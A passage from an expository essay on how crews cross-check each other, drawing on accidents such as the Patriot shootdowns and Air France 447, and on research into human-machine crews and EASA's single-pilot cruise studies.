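After the accident, the military added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. These changes gave the pilots more information instead of adding another person to keep watch. Military authorities investigated 14 officers for possible offences and tried one, the controllers' supervisor on the AWACS, who was acquitted. It can be hard to hold anyone responsible for a failure to which so many people contributed.

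### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Unlike the fighter pilots over northern Iraq, who could have taken another look, the soldiers who operated Patriot air-defence missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq often had no chance to do so. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified his aircraft as a missile too.

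A British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They believed they were the target, so waiting also seemed dangerous. They queried the Tornado's identification equipment but got no friendly reply, probably because that equipment had failed. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have revealed the mistake.

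The main problem here was dependence on one information source. The battery's crew could discuss the classification but had little to compare it with. The lack of a friendly reply seemed to be separate evidence, but it would have been weak evidence even with working equipment on the battery's side, since a broken transponder and an enemy missile both produce silence. A voice or data link to someone with another radar might have solved this problem, but more people at the same console could not have.

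Time pressure made the problem worse by making a second source less useful even where one existed. A crew with one minute can make perhaps one call. If nobody answers at once, the crew must choose between the computer's classification and their own doubts, and an operator needs confidence to act on those doubts when his colleagues could die if he is wrong.

The crew's training made such doubts less likely, because the British inquiry found that the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This made some sense for a system designed to stop heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60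 batteries deployed, the panel estimated that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen.

### Air France Flight 447, 2009

The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced a harder problem than the Portland crew because some of their instruments were wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of their Airbus A330 as it flew at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft had three probes so that its computers could compare their readings, but all three had the same design and iced up at nearly the same time. When the measured speeds no longer made sense, the autopilot disconnected and the two copilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. The captain had recently left the cockpit to rest.

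According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The second copilot partly caught the error. He saw that they were climbing and told his colleague to go back down. But the control sticks on an A330 are not mechanically linked, so he could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling, and his colleagues told him that they had lost control and did not understand what was happening. He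 had not seen how the problem began, and the instruments were now hard to interpret.

The stall warning also became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data needed for the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. A crew who had never identified the stall could easily conclude that lowering the nose was making things worse.

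Unlike the Vincennes crew, who shared a false explanation, the pilots of Flight 447 had no shared explanation. A cross-check compares a person's actions with the team's plan, and after the first few seconds the pilots had no agreed plan. The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute, so one call of "unreliable airspeed, hold this pitch and this power" might have given them time to recover. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were in a stall.

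The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) attributes many failures of automated systems to poor communication about what the automation is doing. Its example is Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after its pilots lost track of the state of the aircraft and its automation. The report recommends that people sometimes do automated tasks themselves, to stay in practice and learn what the automation can't do. For pilots, this means flying by hand more often, but that practice would help a crew in the position of Air France Flight 447 only if it included flying at high altitude with unreliable instruments.

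### Rank and speaking up

The authority gradient, a common explanation for failed cross-checks, fits these accidents less well than might be expected. On the Vincennes, the person who spoke up most insistently was a petty officer with wrong information, and an experienced officer believed him without checking. Over Iraq, the lead pilot was a captain, and the wingman who failed to correct him was his squadron commander, a lieutenant colonel. The usual advice to juniors, to speak up and repeat the message until somebody responds, would not have helped in either case.

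Other evidence shows that rank can be a serious problem. In 1994, the NTSB reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 to which the crew's actions had contributed. The captain was flying in more than four fifths of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. This may be because first officers find it harder to correct a captain's flying than the reverse. But captains may also take the controls when conditions are difficult, which would produce the same pattern even if first officers spoke up readily.

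Experiments can separate these explanations better. In a hospital study that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published in 1966, a man claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. The nurses did not know him, and hospital rules prohibited orders by telephone. Twenty-one would have given the drug if a researcher had not stopped them.

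In 1977, Rank and Jacobson published a similar experiment with 18 nurses, but used a familiar drug, had the caller give the name of a doctor at the hospital and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only two were prepared to give the overdose. Knowing the drug and being able to consult somebody seem to have mattered a great deal, but the experiment changed both at once, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Attitudes in nursing had probably also changed between the studies. Neither experiment included a trained partner who was expected to challenge a specific decision, as a first officer is, so the results may not apply in a cockpit.

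The National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination* describes two leadership patterns behind many accidents and poor simulator flights. In one, an autocratic leader creates a hostile atmosphere, and subordinates withhold information even when it could prevent a catastrophe. In the other, nobody leads, and the crew members don't coordinate. Flight 447 seems closer to the second, since the captain left for his rest without clearly saying which copilot was in charge.

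The same chapter describes a 1987 study by Robert Ginnett, who followed airline crews for three days after their first briefing. Expert observers had already rated some of the captains as outstanding leaders and others as deficient. The better captains used the briefing to invite open communication, explain people's roles and include the cabin crew as part of the team. Ginnett could use what happened in that briefing to predict how well a crew would perform. But captains who brief well may also be better at other parts of the job, so the study does not prove that improving the briefing would improve the crew's performance.

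A flatter hierarchy doesn't guarantee a better answer either. The National Academies summarise research in which groups usually performed between the level of their average member and that of their best one. Groups did better when their more competent members had status and could persuade others, and worse when their less competent members did. An authority gradient therefore does least harm when the senior person is right. Nobody knows in advance when that will be, so a procedure such as confirming the altitude on a console is safer than deciding whom to believe.

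### United Flight 232, 1989

The best-known success story for teamwork training comes from United, the airline involved in the Portland crash. On 19 July 1989, the rear engine of a DC-10 broke apart on a flight from Denver to Chicago. Debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. They steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines.

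Captain Alfred Haynes and his crew had no procedure for losing all three hydraulic systems, because the designers had considered it almost impossible. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help. Haynes had him operate the engine throttles while the others flew the approach, talked to the ground and looked for solutions. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

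Haynes said that the crew would not have made it without CRM training. The NTSB also thought that the pilots' teamwork indicated the training's value. Other pilots who attempted the same approach in a simulator could not land safely, which makes the crew's performance more impressive, but those attempts did not compare crews who had CRM training with crews who didn't.

The case supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Haynes drew on other people's information and skill without giving up command. CRM teaches this, but a captain with the same temperament might have done it without a course. The crew were also lucky that an instructor was on board. Every pilot on Flight 232 knew that something was terribly wrong, and they mainly had to invent a way of flying a crippled aircraft, whereas a cross-check has to reveal an error that the team has not noticed.

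This success also followed a failed check. The engine broke because of a fatigue crack in a metal disk, and the NTSB concluded that United's maintenance inspectors had missed it. The accident appears in the literature as a success of teamwork, but it would have been a case study in failed inspection if the cockpit crew had been less capable.

### What accident reports leave out

We cannot learn from accident reports how often cross-checks work. Suppose pilots enter a dangerously wrong altitude on 10,000 flights, and every error their colleagues miss leads to a crash. Whether colleagues catch 9,990 of the errors or only 9,000, investigators will find that the cross-check failed in every crash. Only the number of crashes differs, and in practice that also depends on many things besides the cross-check.

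The factors that investigators identify may also be common on days when nothing goes wrong. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely used the wrong code inside the no-fly zone and that nobody had told them to stop. By the time of the shootdown, crews in the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. The weaknesses in the safeguards were therefore not enough to cause an accident on most days, though that record did not prove the safeguards were sound. An Air Combat Command official counted over 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown, but without a similar count from an ordinary day, we can't tell which were unusual.

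Witness testimony is another weakness, because witnesses know the outcome and some face punishment for their part in it. Crew members on the Vincennes honestly recalled the airliner descending, but the tapes contradicted them, so the investigators called in medical experts. The lead F-15 pilot's account of the electronic replies changed between the day of the shootdown and his testimony nine days later. Recordings help show what people could see, but not whether they noticed it.

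Line audits supply some of the evidence that accident investigations lack, because observers record errors on flights that end normally. The largest collection of these records comes from audits that University of Texas researchers began in the 1990s. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that observers saw at least one crew error on most flights and that most of these errors led to nothing worse, so airline accidents are a very poor sample of crew errors.

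Crews did not notice or respond to many of the harmless errors, so teamwork doesn't explain why those errors did no harm. The flights ended safely because the error was minor, another safeguard worked or nothing else went wrong. To judge a cross-check, an airline needs to know how many errors the second pilot caught and how many stayed harmless without anyone's help. For example, observers might see 100 errors, of which crews catch 45 and another 40 go uncaught but do no harm. The crews would have caught 45% of the errors, even though 85% ended without harm.

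The National Academies describe ratings of crews on more than 10,000 flight segments, some real and some simulated. At two airlines, observers often gave crews low ratings for failing to question decisions or propose alternatives, managing distractions badly or resolving conflicts poorly. Good briefings and a positive group atmosphere were common reasons for high ratings at both. Reluctance to speak up thus occurs on many flights that land safely, so finding it in the record of a crash doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

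Audits also have limits. Pilots may check more carefully when they are being observed, and observers can miss errors, particularly when both pilots accept a wrong reading and carry on calmly. Few audited flights include a real emergency, so catching most wrong altitude entries on a routine flight shows little about how a crew would respond at night with no reliable airspeed and a stall warning sounding.

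## Simulator studies and proposals for crews that include a machine

The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 stopped because the computers had rejected the airspeed data, and the pilots could not ask the aircraft why, the way they could have asked a human colleague. Shively and colleagues at NASA want crews to be able to question automation in a similar way. For each skill that CRM teaches, they describe a version that engineers could build into a machine.

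### CRM for a machine

The proposed design depends on two-way communication between the pilot and the automation. If a passenger falls ill and the crew has to choose an airport, the automation can compare the options using its sensors and databases, but the pilot may know more about the local hospitals. The pilot should be able to enter that information, see how the options now compare and find out why the system ranks one of them first. The system should also show a confidence level.

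The design also uses *working agreements*, which set out in advance who does what and when those roles change. For example, a crew might let the automation follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then require it to get a pilot's approval before continuing. Airline pilots who have never met can fly together because they follow the same standard procedures, and a working agreement is meant to make a machine equally predictable.

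| What a good colleague does | Proposed machine version | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the plan in a briefing | A screen where the crew enters alternate airports, weather and concerns | Concerns are harder to enter than a flight plan |
| Takes work from a busy partner | Automation takes over agreed tasks when workload rises | The pilot must know which tasks have moved, without another distracting alert |
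| Speaks up | Alerts under agreed conditions, through several channels | The pilot may not listen |
| Tests a partner's idea | A "scratch pad" that predicts the fuel use, arrival time and risk of the pilot's plan | Most automation could not do this when Shively and colleagues wrote |
| Suggests a change of plan | A new route, but only if the benefit passes an agreed threshold | Too many suggestions would overwhelm the pilot |

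The scratch pad could have shown the Portland captain that he would land with far less fuel than he expected. But his flight engineer had already warned him about the fuel, so the prediction would have helped only if he had looked at it and believed it. Shively and colleagues recognise that fear doesn't stop automation from giving a warning, as it can with a person, but they don't know how to make sure that the pilot listens. They leave it to later research to find how a machine could get the pilot's attention the way a crew member can by touching his shoulder.

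Reporting confidence helps only if the confidence is accurate. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, teams that relied on the AIs' confidence scores were right barely half the time. A system must also respond sensibly when a pilot challenges it. A challenge improves the decision if the system recalculates using information the pilot has just supplied, but a system that gives way whenever somebody objects no longer works as a check.

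In a crew that includes a machine, only the people can be held accountable, for example by losing a licence. This may make them less diligent, though it doesn't affect the machine, since an alarm will keep monitoring a gauge whether or not anybody evaluates its performance. Skitka's students made more errors if they thought the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the instruments. A pilot who thinks of the automation as a partner may likewise feel that it shares the responsibility.

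Shively and colleagues offer little evidence that extending CRM to a machine reduces error. They cite two papers from 2017, one about a flight-following task and the other about measuring the effectiveness of human-machine teams, but they report no participants, results or error counts from either. They explain how CRM could be extended but do not test whether such a crew would catch more mistakes.

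### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think that calling a machine a teammate is a mistake. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's objection. He asks whether designers can meet the expectations the word creates, or whether users will "be misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertool" and "active appliance", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

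The review committee accepted that current AI fell well short of a good teammate but wanted to keep the word "teammate". It argued that a soldier's helmet or map is a tool because it has no task of its own, whereas team members depend on each other and act with some independence. An AI system can meet that definition without having a person's abilities or authority. The committee also pointed out that military teams have long included animals. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside the rescuers, and the dogs did not have to search the way a person would.

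The example of the dogs shows that a team can include non-human members, but it doesn't address Shneiderman's worry about trust. An AI system that explains itself in fluent English could easily give people the impression that it understands the whole rescue plan, which few would expect of a dog.

Researchers could easily test whether the word "teammate" matters by giving everybody the same fallible system, calling it a teammate for half of them and a tool for the rest, and counting how often each group accepted its mistakes. In a similar test, Lu and colleagues told some people that a second opinion came from another AI instead of a person. It made little difference, which suggests that labels may matter less than either side thinks. But their participants judged film reviews for a single session, and a label could have more influence on a pilot who hears it throughout training.

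The crew needs to know who does what, whatever people call the machine. This is the best argument for working agreements, and Shneiderman could accept it without accepting the word "teammate". But people may not act on their written duties, as happened with the officers who could have stopped the Black Hawk shootdown.

Responsibility also depends on whether a person has a real chance to intervene. The review cites a NATO working group's list of conditions for meaningful human control over an AI system. People must be free to choose and able to change what the system does, with enough time to do so. They must also understand the situation and be able to predict the system's behaviour. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were formally in control of the missile, but they had too little time and information to meet most of these conditions.

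The National Academies committee judged that human-AI teams will outperform people or AI alone only if people can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its output and control it in time. Tie-breaking procedures like the one Berger and colleagues tested avoid some of these demands. But they need a second person, and aircraft manufacturers are now asking whether airlines can do without one for part of a flight.

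### One pilot in the cruise

On some long flights, airlines carry a third pilot so that the others can rest. Airbus and Dassault have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider aircraft in which two pilots would take turns to rest during the cruise, leaving one alone at the controls. They applied between 2019 and 2022, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit labelled*. Both pilots would still fly the take-off, climb, descent and landing. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. This arrangement is a good practical test of whether a machine can replace a human cross-checker, because the solo pilot would have only automation as backup for two hours or more.

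Current European guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. But the napping pilot stays in the cockpit, and the proposed solo segments would be longer, at 120 to 150 minutes.

EASA commissioned a research group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether a flight with one pilot in the cockpit during cruise could be as safe as a flight with two throughout. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined events that a crew might face, from a change of route to a fire, and found that in many of them nobody would be there to cross-check the pilot's decisions. An aircraft system might check some predictable tasks, such as a change of altitude. Pilots would have to check their other decisions themselves, and a pilot who has misread a situation may well misread it again.

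A machine that checks the pilot would also need its own source of information. The researchers mention falsified satellite navigation signals that make the aircraft appear to be in the wrong place. No alarm sounds, because the false position looks plausible. A checking system that used the same signals would miss the error, as would a second pilot who looked only at the display. A second pilot who looked outside might notice that the coastline is on the wrong side.

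### What happened in the simulators

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one of two simulator experiments the researchers ran, held in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each run, the captain left the cockpit as if to rest, and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires became steadily more ill. In the other, two hydraulic faults led to a double failure that required a long list of actions. The solo pilot decided when to call the captain back. The researchers recorded video and flight data, and the pilots filled in questionnaires about their workload and situational awareness.

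Captains returned about two minutes after the call. The procedure then barred them from acting or helping with decisions for another 15 minutes to simulate the grogginess of waking up, since they had actually been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar. Most crews found this rule hard to follow. Several pilots said that a fixed waiting time would not work on a real flight, and crews thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and watch.

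While dealing with the sick passenger, one solo pilot chose an unsuitable airport. Nobody corrected the mistake until the captain returned and the two pilots worked through the decision together, using a standard list of facts, options and risks. Pilots who called for help early reported a lower workload than those who waited. During the hydraulic failure, the solo pilot's workload varied a lot between crews and was sometimes high.

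The choice of the wrong airport is a good example of an error caught by a second judgement, but it is only one error. Every run began with a pilot flying alone, so we don't know how often two-person crews would have made the same choice. Rutten and colleagues say they had too few participants for statistics and meant only to identify possible hazards.

The experiment also used a present-day cockpit with new written procedures, so it tested what happens when the second pilot leaves but not whether a new machine could do that pilot's checking. The manufacturers say their aircraft will have new systems to support the solo pilot, but they gave the researchers no details, so nobody could estimate how well the systems would work.

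The second experiment, described in EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, put five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking. Four of the five reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews dealt with an engine fire about equally well whether or not they had just cut a solo segment short. This is only mildly reassuring, because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and an experiment with five crews could have missed a large difference. Afterwards, pilots said it was hard to come together as a crew again.

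### Noticing that a colleague is unwell

Pilots sitting side by side notice if their colleague stops making sense, sweats or begins to nod. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice it, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues argue that a machine would have to do about as well, and they found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

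Each alternative has a weakness. Software could look for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may enter no commands for long stretches of the cruise. Cameras can measure how far the eyelids have closed, but may be unreliable in changing light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Heart and brain sensors would measure more, but pilots would probably refuse to wear them. The aircraft could prompt the pilot to respond at intervals, as some trains do, but this could interrupt other work.

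A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a second pilot took to notice in the 1971 study. The crew member might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Pollitt and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology, writing in their May 2026 review of CRM that machine learning can now detect physiological signs of rising workload long before a pilot's performance visibly suffers. But a useful alarm must also avoid false alerts over thousands of uneventful hours. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one solo segment in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm on one segment in 1,000. It would wake the resting pilot needlessly about 100 times for every real incapacitation.

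Even with a perfect alarm, the resting pilot could not provide a second judgement immediately. Research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. The solo pilot also could not leave the seat, although healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average.

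A second pilot is an imperfect safeguard too. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports on a survey that 7,200 European pilots answered for their association in August and September 2026. Of these, 76.8% said they had had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The true figure could be lower, because pilots worried about fatigue may have been more likely to respond. The survey supports the manufacturers' argument that pilots need more rest, but it also suggests that a pilot alone in a quiet cockpit could fall asleep with nobody there to notice.

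### The regulator, the manufacturers and the unions

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that solo cruising was as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not show that it is more dangerous. They relied on small experiments and limited information about the new technology, and their conclusion partly reflects who bears the burden of proof.

EASA accepts the conclusion and says cockpit technology must develop further before the agency explores the idea again. Its 2025 safety plan focuses on "smart cockpit" systems that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. Airlines would first use them with two pilots on board, and EASA would consider new ways of operating only if the data showed the systems made flying safer.

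This approach should produce much better evidence than the simulators did. If a smart cockpit records every warning it gives, analysts can count the errors it catches that both pilots missed, and those it misses that a pilot catches. They can also check whether pilots become less careful when they have another backup, as people often did in the laboratory. But this approach can't show how a tired pilot would behave alone for two hours, because a colleague will always be in the next seat.

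Pilots' unions want a firmer refusal of solo cruising. Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, a Romanian report based on a Politico article, describes how EASA set out in 2023 to write rules that would allow solo cruising, but later planned to assess new cockpit technology first and to propose rules for using smart cockpits safely. Tanja Harter, the president of the European Cockpit Association, replied that the plan still mentioned the idea explicitly and that manufacturers would keep pushing for it. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. IFALPA's claim goes further than the EASA study, which found no adequate replacement so far but did not conclude that one was impossible.

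Airbus had argued before the study that solo cruising would give pilots a better balance between work and rest on long flights. Airbus would probably continue its research, according to afm.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). The unions say the real motive is money, since an airline could stop carrying a third pilot on some routes. Rutten and colleagues did not expect such savings under the present limits on pilots' working hours. They thought savings might be possible if regulators let a crew of two work longer shifts, so the safety dispute is partly about those limits.

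### Training people and AI together

Two-pilot crews will need to work with more AI whether or not solo cruising is introduced. Pollitt and colleagues want CRM to train them to challenge and verify its output. Takacs and colleagues, whom they cite, predict that AI will do most of the monitoring and routine work while people handle abnormal and dangerous situations. They propose a new form of CRM in which the AI is a full teammate.

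If that prediction is right, training will have to make up for lost practice. A pilot who rarely monitors the aircraft would have to take over after something had gone wrong, when the instruments might be hard to interpret, which is roughly what happened to the captain of Flight 447. Telling pilots to verify the AI's output would probably not be enough, since explaining automation bias helped Skitka's students but ordering them to check made no clear difference.

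The proposals are still general. None of Pollitt and colleagues' five closing recommendations for improving CRM specifically mentions AI, and their paper describes no trial in which researchers counted crews' errors after training with an AI system. In Gor and colleagues' study, trivia players became much better over a tournament at choosing between two AIs, which is a little indirect evidence that practice helps. But the players could see the right answers soon afterwards, whereas a pilot may never learn that a system's advice was slightly wrong.

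Shively and colleagues suggest that the machine could learn too, perhaps by storing each pilot's preferred style of communication in a profile that follows the pilot between aircraft. This could make alerts easier to understand, but it would also make the automation less standard. If the system warns the captain and the first officer differently, each may find it harder to predict what the other will see or hear. Pilots who have never met can work together partly because the aircraft behaves the same way for both.

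An airline could test joint training in its regular simulator sessions. Half of the crews would practise with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and would learn after each decision whether the advice was right. The other half would spend the same time on ordinary CRM training. Six months later, both groups would fly new scenarios with both right and wrong advice, so researchers could see whether the joint training had reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. If crews without the joint training followed wrong advice half the time and the training reduced that to 35%, the airline would need about 170 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if each crew received several wrong recommendations.
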